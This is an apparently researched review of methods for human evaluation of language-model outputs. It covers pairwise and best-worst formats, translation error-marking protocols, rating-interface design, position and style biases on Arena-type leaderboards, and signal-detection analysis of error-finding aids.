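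No set of scores can fit this result, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. If the A–B pair comes up twice as often as the others, the model ranks A first and B last, although nobody's opinion has changed. A single rater can produce the same cycle of preferences by judging one pair on safety, the next on clarity and the third on detail.

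Researchers can detect the problem by comparing the predicted win rate for each pair with the actual one. Readers cannot see any mismatch if a leaderboard publishes only the scores. Where the mismatches are large, separate rankings for each criterion or group of raters would be more informative than one overall list.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, the rater sees a small set of outputs, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If the rater picks A as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. These two choices show the rater's preference in five of the six possible pairs, all but B and C.

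The simplest score for an output is

(times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

An output that appears in eight sets and is the best in five and the worst in one scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. One that also appears in eight sets but is never the best and is the worst in six scores −0.75. The score runs from −1 to 1. An output that divides opinion, with three picks as best and three as worst, scores 0, the same as an average output that nobody picks as either. The score also depends on the other outputs in the set, since a good answer that always appears next to a better one will never be the best.

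*Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (Haider, Perschl and Rehbein, 2025) used the method to measure how common animals were according to Bavarian foresters' notes from 1845. It covered 1,000 notes with 2,000 sets of four, whereas comparing every pair once would have taken 499,500 judgements. Language models made most of the judgements, but seven people also judged samples. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.59 on the best item and 0.60 on the worst, on a coefficient where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The notes were mostly three to ten words long, and four long chatbot answers would be much harder to keep in mind.

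### Marking errors

In error marking, the rater highlights each fault and rates its severity. The two main protocols come from machine translation, and *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes both as de facto gold standards at WMT. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater highlights the faulty words, assigns a category such as terminology or style, and marks the error as major or minor. A common formula then subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a lighter protocol that Kocmi and colleagues introduced, the rater marks major and minor errors without categories, then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view.

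In one example, a system working from English to German translated "collards" as cabbages and "chard" as lard in a line about transplanting collards, kale and chard. The ESA rater gave the translation 17 out of 100. Under the MQM formula, it would score −10 if both errors were major.

The MQM penalty grows with the length of the text. If a passage and its translation are both repeated, the penalty doubles, although the translation is no worse. For chatbots, the formula would penalise long answers because they have more places to go wrong, while dividing by length would reward padding. ESA's overall score avoids this problem but brings back the differences in how raters use a scale.

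Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA and MQM on English–German translations from 12 systems and one human translator, using WMT's earlier MQM ratings as the standard. ESA and a new round of MQM each ranked 74 of the 78 pairs in the same order as the standard. ESA raters typically took 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for MQM specialists, who earned twice as much per hour.

The marks were much less consistent than the rankings. WMT's original raters had marked an average of 3.37 errors per passage, while the new MQM raters marked 0.53 in the same translations. When these new raters repeated the work two months later, only 29.3% of the errors overlapped at all between the two rounds. The team also damaged some translations by replacing a few words with random ones. ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but highlighted the random words only 56% of the time, compared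 with 76% for MQM raters. The absence of marks is therefore weak evidence that a passage is correct, especially under ESA.

Even so, WMT's 2026 evaluation used ESA to collect 561,481 error marks on 102,060 items from 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

Errors are harder to mark in chatbot answers than in translations because raters often have no source text to check each sentence against. Raters also have nothing to highlight when an answer omits something. ESA provides a "missing" tag for omissions, which would suit the long answer about ibuprofen, since its serious fault is a missing warning. But only a rater who already knows about ibuprofen's interaction with lisinopril would use the tag.

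### Marking errors side by side

Researchers can also combine error marking with comparison by showing two translations of the same text together. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three arrangements: MQM on one translation at a time, MQM on two side by side, and side-by-side ranking without error marking. In the ranking, raters judged one translation better or much better than the other, or the two about the same. The texts were news items that 2023 systems had translated from Chinese to English or from English to German. For each language pair, the team chose five pairs of systems with no clear difference on an automatic metric. The raters were professional translators, and the same three judged each translation in all three arrangements.

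The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The last two rows show how often raters who marked an error in one translation marked the same error in the other.

| Measure | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Ranking only, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
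| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Same error marked in both, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Same error marked in both, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |

The rise in ties is probably an improvement. If a rater marks an error in one translation but overlooks the same error in the other, two equally good translations get different scores. Raters are less likely to do this when they see both translations together. Many true ties are plausible because the systems were of similar quality. Ranking without error marking may also produce ties because raters miss small differences. This kind of ranking reversed the order of one English–German pair, though that could be chance. Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than MQM.

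The side-by-side arrangement may not fully explain the more consistent marking. Song and colleagues used single-translation ratings from 2023 and collected the side-by-side ratings in 2024. Raters also became more consistent across translations they never saw together, from 26.8% to 46.9% in Chinese–English. The researchers suggest that side-by-side work sharpened the raters' standards, but another year of practice could have had the same effect.

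Zouhar and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the number of translations on the screen within a single campaign. Showing three translations instead of one cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between two raters from 20 points to 17. Some of the time saved may reflect less thorough marking, since raters marked 1.5 errors per passage instead of 1.9. Raters did not become more consistent with themselves. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen, which is small compared with most gaps between systems. WMT (2026) planned to use this kind of side-by-side evaluation in its 2026 campaign.

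### Four formats on the same texts

Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tested whether the evaluation format changes the ranking of language models. They gave four models from early 2024, now outdated, a short text from a company's internal website and had them use it to explain why the company runs listening tests. The researchers kept one good and one bad output from each model. Twenty people judged these eight texts, with five people using each format. Three groups used ten criteria, covering honesty, comprehensibility and their components, while the best-worst group judged only honesty and comprehensibility.

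The table's projected figures are the team's calculations of how many raters a study would need to compare the four models and how much those raters would cost at €12 an hour.

| Format | Order of models, best first | Minutes per rater | Projected raters | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Yes or no for each criterion | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
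| Best-worst scaling | GPT-4, Mistral, Llama, Luminous | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Pairwise comparison | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama, Mistral | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

GPT-4 came first in every format, but the order of the other models varied between formats. Mistral came last under best-worst scaling according to the paper's text, but second according to the scores in its appendix. With five raters per format, chance alone could reorder models this close, and Popp and colleagues say the study was too small for meaningful comparisons between models.

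GPT-4's lead also depends on the team's decision to count each model's better and worse texts equally. GPT-4's better text did not have the highest total in any format. It won because its worse text was still a proper answer, whereas Luminous's was just a list of letters from A to E.

The projected costs are uncertain for the same reason. Pairwise comparison is projected to cost about 22 times as much as the five-point scale, but it took only 2.3 times as long per person. The rest of the gap comes from the projected number of raters, which is based on differences seen among five people. The number of raters needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference a study has to detect. If the true difference on the five-point scale is half as large as it looked, the study needs about 128 raters instead of 32, and the cost rises to about €677.

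The times are also hard to compare. The pairwise group judged all 28 possible pairs on ten criteria, making 280 choices at about 13 seconds each, while the five-point group gave 80 scores at about 20 seconds each. A single comparison was quicker than a single rating, but the pairwise format took longer overall because the study used every pair. The fast pace of the comparisons may also reflect boredom, since three of the five people in the pairwise group found the task tedious or exhausting, and some admitted to skimming. In the yes-or-no group, two of the five wanted an answer such as "partly true". The five-point group mostly liked its scale but disliked the scrolling, one of the interface problems that led the same researchers to work on a better page design.

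### Rating first and comparing later

A study can change formats partway through. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, October 2026) considers how to find the best few items in a large pool when each judgement costs money. Early on, comparisons are wasteful because many of them pit two poor items against each other. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings quickly show which items are worth pursuing. Comparisons are better for separating two very good items, since both would get a thumbs-up.

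Their algorithm treats both kinds of judgement as evidence about one hidden quality score per item, using a model close to Thurstone's. In this model a rating is a comparison with a fixed threshold. After each answer, the algorithm updates its estimates and picks the rating or comparison with the largest expected reduction in serious selection errors for its price. Comparisons also give information about items not on the screen. If A beats B and C beats D, a later win for B over C raises the estimate for A and lowers it for D.

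Goldberger and Rudi tested the method on simulated raters, who were right 75% of the time on ratings and 85% on comparisons. The pools held 10 to 160 items, and the budget was enough for four ratings per item. In a typical case, the method used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, then gradually moved to comparisons near the cutoff. Goldberger and Rudi measured the quality lost by not selecting the true best items. Ratings alone lost between 1.34 and 15.9 times as much quality as the method that combined ratings and comparisons.

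Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixed method when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. When a comparison cost three times as much, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixed method. A simple schedule that split the budget evenly between ratings and comparisons came close to the full mixed method in some cases, but it did worse in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29%.

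No human raters took part, so these figures show what the method can gain if people behave roughly as modelled. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also the coarsest kind of rating, and a five-point scale might separate good items better. In the study by Popp and colleagues, a comparison took less time than a rating once people knew the texts, and quicker comparisons would weaken the case for starting with ratings.

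### Choosing one answer and rating the other higher

Different formats do not always measure the same thing, although combining them assumes that they do. In a preference reversal, a person chooses A over B but gives B the higher score when rating them separately. The psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed in 1996 that this happens because some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison, so they count for more when the options appear together.

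Raters could easily rank the two answers about ibuprofen differently depending on whether they see them separately or side by side. Alone, the long answer might get a 4 because it reads well and nothing seems to be missing, while the three-sentence answer gets a 3 because it looks thin. Side by side, the rater notices that the long answer lacks the short one's warning and chooses the short answer. The comparison gives the better verdict here, but with another pair it might draw attention to a difference in length that would bother nobody who read only one answer. Patients usually see a single answer, so separate ratings are closer to their experience, but raters who see only one answer can also miss the same problems that patients would.

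Dsouza and Kovatchev come closest to measuring such reversals with chatbot answers. Students rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same responses in 720 pairs. Their choice matched their ratings in 60% of cases. In about 28%, they had a preference in one format but not in the other. In the remaining 12%, they chose one response but rated the other higher. The students did not repeat either format, so some of these reversals may be ordinary changes of mind.

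The study also casts doubt on the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Two students agreed on the better response about as well when they chose directly (weighted kappa 0.40) as when the researchers inferred their preference from their ratings (0.38). Only about a quarter of the items that divided the students most in one format also did so in the other. In Song and colleagues' English–German data, side-by-side ranking did little better than single-translation MQM, and the large gain came from marking errors in both translations together.

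### Which format suits which purpose

Pairwise comparison is a sensible default for ranking models that are close in quality. Raters need little training, and a public site can collect millions of votes. Raters should be able to declare a tie, and researchers should check the votes for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, before trusting a single ranking. With few models and raters, researchers can show two or three outputs on one screen and have each one scored, which gives both a ranking and a measure of how good each output is.

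A developer deciding whether a model is good enough to release needs an absolute standard, which comparisons can't provide. A labelled scale can provide one if its points describe consequences, such as "safe to follow without checking". This matters most for safety, since the clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues often chose between answers they had rated equally harmless.

Error marking is worth its cost when someone will use the marks, for example to repair a model or to train an automated judge to locate mistakes. MQM's categories help identify the kinds of mistakes a model makes. If the aim is only to rank translation systems, ESA produces much the same ranking for less money. Neither protocol suits raters who don't know enough to notice what is missing.

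Best-worst scaling suits ranking large collections of short items, such as a thousand one-line summaries. For picking the best five of a hundred candidate outputs, quickly rating them all and then comparing the leaders takes less effort, even without Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, partly because developers expect comparisons to be more reliable than ratings. The evidence for this is thin, so a developer could collect both from the same raters on a sample of pairs before paying for the full dataset. Pairs where the choice and the ratings conflict are worth rechecking, since training a reward model on the choices alone would count them as clear wins.

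## What raters see, in what order and for how long

Two studies that use the same question and scale can get different answers because the rating page in one of them hides the definitions behind an icon or always shows the same model's output on the left. Controlled experiments on such details are rare, and much of the evidence comes from redesigns that changed several things at once or from the records of voting sites.

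### Where the instructions and the texts sit

The four-format study by Popp and colleagues had problems besides scrolling. For *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched and interviewed the same 20 people, then built a new page for the five-point scale and tried it with five other people.

On the original page, raters could see a criterion's definition only by holding the mouse over a small "i" icon. The definition appeared after a delay, so many people missed it, and clicking the icon took the rater to the top of the page instead. Most participants struggled to find the instructions and definitions, and some needed the experimenter to tell them where to look. Nobody could have told from the scores alone that some raters had missed the definitions.

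The page for the five-point scale listed the ten criteria one below another, so the text being rated moved out of view as the rater worked down the list. The rater then had to scroll back or rely on memory. All five people in that group complained about this and suggested keeping the text on the screen.

The new page showed the source text and the generated text side by side in a fixed panel, with lines of at most 60 characters. It put all ten criteria into one table, which roughly halved the page's length, and styled each criterion as a link that opened its definition. The team also added an introductory page and rewrote the comment prompt to ask only for the reasons behind a rating.

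| Measure | Original page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the eight texts | 22 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Average length of a person's comments | 52 words | 177 words |
| Midpoint ratings, out of 400 | 59 | 33 |
| Reliability (intraclass correlation) | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The paper reports a 16-minute increase in time, but its averages for the separate texts add up to an increase of about 14 minutes. People spent most of the extra time writing comments. Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the new page also led people to think more slowly and carefully. This is possible, since having to explain a rating may make a person reconsider it.

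The fall in midpoint ratings is harder to interpret. The original scale had different labels for each criterion, while on the new one raters marked how strongly they agreed with a statement, so a 3 may no longer have meant the same thing. Each version also had five raters who gave 80 ratings each, so one person could account for the whole difference of 26 ratings. The change in reliability is tiny, and the paper gives the same 95% interval, −0.18 to 0.26, for both figures. An interval should contain its own estimate, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

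The missed definitions are better evidence, because watching five people is often enough to discover that a page has a problem, though not to estimate how much the problem changes the scores. Even on the new page, two of the five had trouble finding the definitions, and one lost sight of the answer scale while scrolling. Printing short definitions next to the questions would be safer.

Raters may like a new page without agreeing more when they use it. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, redesigned a page with the help of six trained raters who had used the old one for six months. Average agreement (kappa) fell from 0.59 to 0.46. The drop may have come from the task rather than the layout, because the new page also asked raters to rank the best summaries instead of choosing one. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 judgements,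 as the raters got used to the tool. All the raters called its new highlighting feature useful, although one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people whose jobs depend on the work may feel they have to praise the tool.

### The same protocol in two tools

In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison of their new translation evaluation tool, also called Pearmut, with Appraise, the older platform that WMT used for its campaigns. Ten bilingual speakers judged 540 translations with the same protocol, Error Span Annotation. Each rater switched tools after every three documents, so a strict or slow rater affected the results for both tools.

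Raters took an average of 124 seconds per translation in Pearmut and 145 in Appraise, a difference that could be chance. They marked similar numbers of errors with both tools, and the three models ranked in the same order with similar scores. Satisfaction differed much more, with raters giving Pearmut 8.3 out of 10 for clarity and Appraise 6.0, mainly because Pearmut responded faster and made the texts easier to read in parallel.

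The better page thus made the work more pleasant without visibly changing the measurement. This result suits WMT, which adopted Pearmut for its 2026 evaluation, but the study was small and the tool's developers ran it. Ease of setup may matter more. Five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to get a working example in Pearmut and 25 minutes in Appraise, which two of them failed to set up. Zouhar and Kocmi also found that 55 of 82 recent papers on translation models reported no human evaluation, which they attribute partly to awkward tools.

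### Left and right, first and second

A person comparing two answers has to read one first. That answer may set the standard for the other, or the rater may remember it less clearly by the time they decide, so reading order can bias the rater toward either answer, depending on how the page presents them.

Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists two biases in the resulting votes, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Perhaps voters had grown used to that company's style. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), raters received answers one after the other and scored the second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

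Researchers usually address this bias by randomizing which side each answer appears on. In a small study, chance can still give one model the better side 14 times out of 20, so researchers may prefer counterbalancing, which puts each model in each position equally often. Both methods keep the bias from favoring one model, but it still affects individual votes. If two raters both tend to pick the answer on the left, and they see two equally good answers in opposite positions, they will pick different ones and seem to disagree about quality. Broukhim and colleagues think this probably lowered agreement among their raters.

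Researchers can also estimate the bias and subtract it. In the Bradley-Terry model, this takes one extra term:

P(left answer wins) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b + p)),

where a and b are the scores of the models on the left and right, and p is the advantage of being on the left. If p is 0.1, the left answer wins 52.5% of the votes between two equally good models. Arena has added terms of this kind for both of its biases, but its changelog does not give their size.

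### The order of the items

A mediocre answer can look good after a terrible one, and raters who judge many answers gain practice but also get tired. Counterbalancing helps here too. With three models, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each model in each position once, but B comes directly after A twice, while A never comes directly after B. If A is terrible, B can look better than it is. Using all six possible orders balances these comparisons. With more than a few items, it is simpler to shuffle them separately for each rater.

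Random assignment can also match raters and models unevenly. Pearmut has a mode that gives each rater a random item from those remaining. This saves time, but Zouhar and Kocmi warn that a pessimistic rater may then see one model's outputs more often than the others'. Assigning the items in advance avoids this but creates more work when a rater drops out.

Broukhim and colleagues had each person judge 20 pairs and found that raters got faster as they went on, but tiredness did not shift their average scores. The researchers conclude that sessions of up to an hour are viable. At the average pace, though, 20 pairs took about 45 minutes in audio and 26 in text, so an hour of reading is well beyond what they tested. Steady averages also can't rule out careless work, since a bored rater's scores may become more random without becoming higher or lower.

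### Hiding the models' names

A rater who knows which company made an answer may judge the company instead of the answer. Arena's blind voting guards against this, but users can get around it by asking a model its name. Arena uses a language model to find and discard such conversations, which accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025. The filter can't catch a voter who recognizes a favorite chatbot from its style. Because Arena discards the votes it knows are not blind, its ranking can't show how much results would change if voters saw the models' names.

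Even with blinding, developers can tailor a model to the voters. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* lets developers test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels and see the results privately. If a developer tests five equally good variants, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will on average be almost 6 points too high. That is nearly as much as the 7-point gap between Arena's top two models. Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, and those votes should reduce the error due to chance.

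New votes will not remove an advantage that a model gains by suiting voters' tastes. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 optimized for human preference and should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version and changed its policies, according to the statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

### Length, formatting and loading time

Long answers look thorough, and headings and lists make them easy to skim. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how strongly this can sway votes. On Scale's site, users occasionally compare the model they are chatting with against another, with both names hidden. An answer won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (A token is a word or part of a word, and ties account for some of the remaining votes.)

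Voters also favored answers with richer formatting and, more surprisingly, answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people took the wait as a sign of deeper thought. The table shows how the ranks of four models, all since overtaken, changed when Scale adjusted for each feature. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to tell apart.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
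|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Formatting explains o3's rise from ninth to fifth. Scale displayed each model's raw output, and o3 often left out the codes that produce headings and bold type. A developer building a product on o3 could ask it for formatting. Researchers who care only about content can avoid the problem by displaying every answer in the same plain style, but they then lose any real benefit of good layout.

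Asking about accuracy separately may not be enough. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Scoring each quality separately made language models better judges, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments.

### How Arena adjusts for style

Arena's own adjustment dates from August 2024, when the research group behind the site published LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) to explain why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, treat style almost as if it were another competitor with its own score. They count each answer's tokens, headings, bold passages and lists. For length, they then calculate

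z = (tokens in left answer − tokens in right answer) / (tokens in both).

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The fitted model is then

P(left answer wins) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b + cz)),

where c is the pull of length, which the fitting estimates from the votes along with the models' scores. The other features get similar terms.

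If the long answer about ibuprofen has 600 tokens and the short one has 100, z is 0.71 with the long answer on the left. If c were 0.5, the long answer would get 59% of the votes from length alone. A model that always wrote such long answers and won 59% of the votes against a model that always wrote such short ones would get the same adjusted score as that model, but the ordinary ranking would place it higher.

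With the first adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. But Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational. A model that works through a problem step by step may write a longer answer that is also more likely to be right, and the adjustment can then treat the benefit of the reasoning as an effect of length. It would also penalise an answer about ibuprofen that was longer because it included the warning. Researchers could separate the effects of length and content by showing randomly chosen voters a shortened version of an answer with the same content. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting.

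LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to include the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds, with the same limitation. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying the style adjustment by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently and the effect needed more study. It still published a style-adjusted text ranking in 2026. After the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent Gemini model was missing from the public data, Arena updated the file by hand.

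The site has also changed from a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley, into a company. By June 2026, its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Some of its newer rankings depend less on votes. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents partly by what users do, such as downloading a file, trying again or expressing disapproval. These signals don't require users to state a preference, but the page can still influence them, for instance by making the download button easy or hard to find.

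### Reading an answer and hearing it

Developers of voice assistants often take answers that people rated as text and convert them to speech, assuming the ratings still apply. Broukhim and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of chatbot answers. They randomly assigned 94 people to read the answers or hear them in a synthetic voice, and each answer got about nine ratings in each medium. The answer with the higher average rating was the same in both media for only 53 of the 100 pairs.

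That figure exaggerates the effect of the medium. Two groups of readers would also often pick different winners when the answers are nearly equal, and the winner was more often the same in both media when there was a clear gap between the answers. Still, the effect of the medium varied between questions by more than chance would explain under the researchers' model, though it didn't favor the first or second answer overall. The winner changed in 68% of the questions that couldn't be understood without the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the others.

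The two groups also seem to have judged differently. Longer answers got higher scores in both media, but the effect was about 40% larger in text, where readers can see an answer's length at a glance. The evidence for that difference is borderline. In their written reasons, readers more often mentioned detail, while listeners more often mentioned help and the user. When listeners picked a winner, their scores for the two answers differed by an average of 28 points, compared with 42 for readers. A more expressive voice brought the listeners' average closer to the readers', so the main voice's flat delivery may explain part of the difference.

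The obvious remedy is to have people judge answers in the medium users will receive them in. This takes longer, since each pair took 136 seconds in audio and 79 in text. All the answers were written to be read, so the study can't show how people would compare answers that a model had composed for speech.

### Brief glimpses and enforced reading

Psychologists who study perception often control how long people see something. They may use an adaptive staircase, a procedure that makes the task harder after a correct response and easier after a mistake. HYPE, which Zhou, Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2019, applied the staircase to generated images. A rater saw an image for a fraction of a second and said whether it was real or generated, and the response determined how long the next image stayed on the screen.

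Suppose each correct response shortens the next viewing by 10 milliseconds and each mistake lengthens it by 30. The time stops drifting when the two changes balance. If p is the chance of a correct response, this happens when

10p = 30(1 − p), so p = 0.75.

The staircase settles near the viewing time at which the rater is right three times out of four. A longer time means the images are more realistic. Most trials take place close to this threshold, so the procedure wastes few on images that are far too easy or too hard. HYPE also had a cheaper version without a time limit that counted how often people were wrong.

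The staircase stops working once people can't tell the images apart at any viewing time. A rater who guesses is right half the time, so the viewing time rises by an average of 10 milliseconds per trial until it reaches the maximum. The result then depends on the maximum the researchers chose. Later work has varied viewing time without searching for a single threshold. In an online experiment with more than 50,000 participants, Kamali and colleagues (2025) found that viewing time, scene complexity and the kinds of flaws in the image all affected how well people told generated images from photographs.

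With text, researchers more often worry that raters look too briefly. Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, asked people to rate how much each remark in a debate added to what the group already knew. Raters first had to read a summary of the earlier discussion, about 250 words long. Whenever a new part of the debate loaded, the page locked the rating buttons for 60 seconds, roughly the time an average reader needs to read the summary. Broukhim and colleagues similarly required listeners to play audio to the end before they could skip or replay anything.

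A lock guarantees only that the page stays open. The rater may look at a phone for a minute, and a fast reader has to wait for no reason. Chen and colleagues' raters agreed fairly well, but all of them had the lock, so the lock may have made no difference. Removing the lock for a random half of the raters would show whether the wait improves their judgements.

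## Visual aids for finding errors and comparing outputs

A rater can spend a minute on an answer and still miss the one wrong sentence in it. To help, designers add visual aids, such as highlights on doubtful phrases, the passage an answer came from, or a diagram of the model's reasoning. Raters usually like these aids, but many studies measure only that and don't check whether raters find more errors with them.

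### Planted errors and signal detection

To test whether a visual aid helps raters find errors, researchers can run a planted-error study, in which they put mistakes into some of a set of correct outputs so that they know where the errors are. They then randomly assign raters to work with or without the aid and count what each group flags. Kocmi and colleagues used the same idea when they swapped random words into translations. Outputs with planted errors should match the correct ones in length and style, since otherwise raters can spot them without checking any facts. Even then, the mistakes that models really make may be harder to see than planted ones.

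The correct outputs matter as much as the damaged ones. A rater who flags an output with an error scores a hit, and a rater who flags a correct output raises a false alarm. Signal detection theory uses both rates to separate a rater's ability from their readiness to flag. Like Thurstone's account of comparisons, it assumes that each output makes an impression whose strength varies, in this case an impression of being wrong. Outputs with errors make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the rater flags any output whose impression passes a personal threshold. Two numbers then describe the rater:

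d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(80%) is 0.84, because 80% of the curve lies below 0.84, and z(20%) is −0.84. The sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance, in standard deviations, between the rater's average impressions of wrong and correct outputs. It is 0 when the rater can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two averages, negative for a rater who flags readily and positive for one who flags reluctantly.

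Suppose raters without highlights flag 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. Their d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and their c is 0. With highlights, they flag 90% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones, so d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 and c is −0.51. They catch more errors because they flag more answers overall, but they are slightly worse at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. If the raters without highlights had lowered their threshold until they flagged 40% of correct answers, they would have caught 92% of the wrong ones.

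The extra flags can take a lot of work to check. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the raters with highlights catch 45 of them instead of 40, but they also flag 380 correct answers instead of 190. A hospital might accept this if a pharmacist can clear a false alarm in seconds. But it could get much the same result by telling raters to flag any answer they doubt, which costs less than building a highlighter.

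Overall accuracy can hide the difference because it depends on how many answers are wrong. In this example, raters without highlights are right 80% of the time, regardless of how many answers are wrong. Raters with highlights are right 69% of the time if 30% of the answers are wrong, but 87% of the time if 90% are wrong. A researcher could make the same highlights look harmful or helpful by changing the number of planted errors.

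The formulas fail when a rater has a hit rate of 100% or no false alarms, because z is then infinite. This happens often when each person judges only a few items. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the same theory to chatbots that refuse unsafe requests, uses a log-linear correction. The usual version adds 0.5 to each count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the total it is divided by, so 10 hits out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

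Real highlights can produce the pattern in the example. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones.

### Colored text

The most common aid colors a text by how well each part matches a trusted source. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested six versions on 208 IBM employees, in two experiments of 104 people each. In the first, participants read an answer about Beyoncé's films, about half of which was wrong, next to a source text. They saw the answer plain and then in all six versions, which colored every part from red to green, colored only the doubtful parts, or added a numerical score to every part. Each of these three styles had one version that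 marked whole phrases and one that marked single terms.

Participants preferred the version that colored every phrase. All six versions raised trust in the system, from 2.6 out of 7 for the plain text to between 3.2 and 3.6. Participants found the answer easier to check with every phrase colored (4.7 against 4.3). In the second experiment, which used a medical question and one about human resources, that advantage shrank to 5.0 against 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. In that experiment, scores next to every term made checking feel harder (3.6 on average).

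Trust should not rise after a system gives a half-wrong answer, but Do and colleagues offer a reassuring explanation for why it did. Participants who had thought the plain answer accurate trusted the system less once they saw the colors, while those who had noticed errors trusted it more, perhaps because it now marked its own mistakes. Some of this change would happen anyway, since people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to rate nearer the middle the next time. Everyone also saw the plain version first, so practice may have affected the later ratings. The experiments did not measure how many errors people found or how long they took, so they can help designers choose a display that people like, but not one that makes raters more accurate.

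### Confidence labels and underlines

A simpler display gives the whole answer one label, such as "high confidence". Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. The answer was wrong in half of the conditions, such as advice to water the plant every day. Most participants also saw a high-confidence or low-confidence cue, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

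Among people who saw a confidence cue, answers with a high-confidence cue got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and those with a low-confidence cue got 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the cue affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. The cue's effect was no smaller for wrong answers. High-confidence cues also led to somewhat more trust, but the type of cue stopped making a difference once participants learned whether the answer was right.

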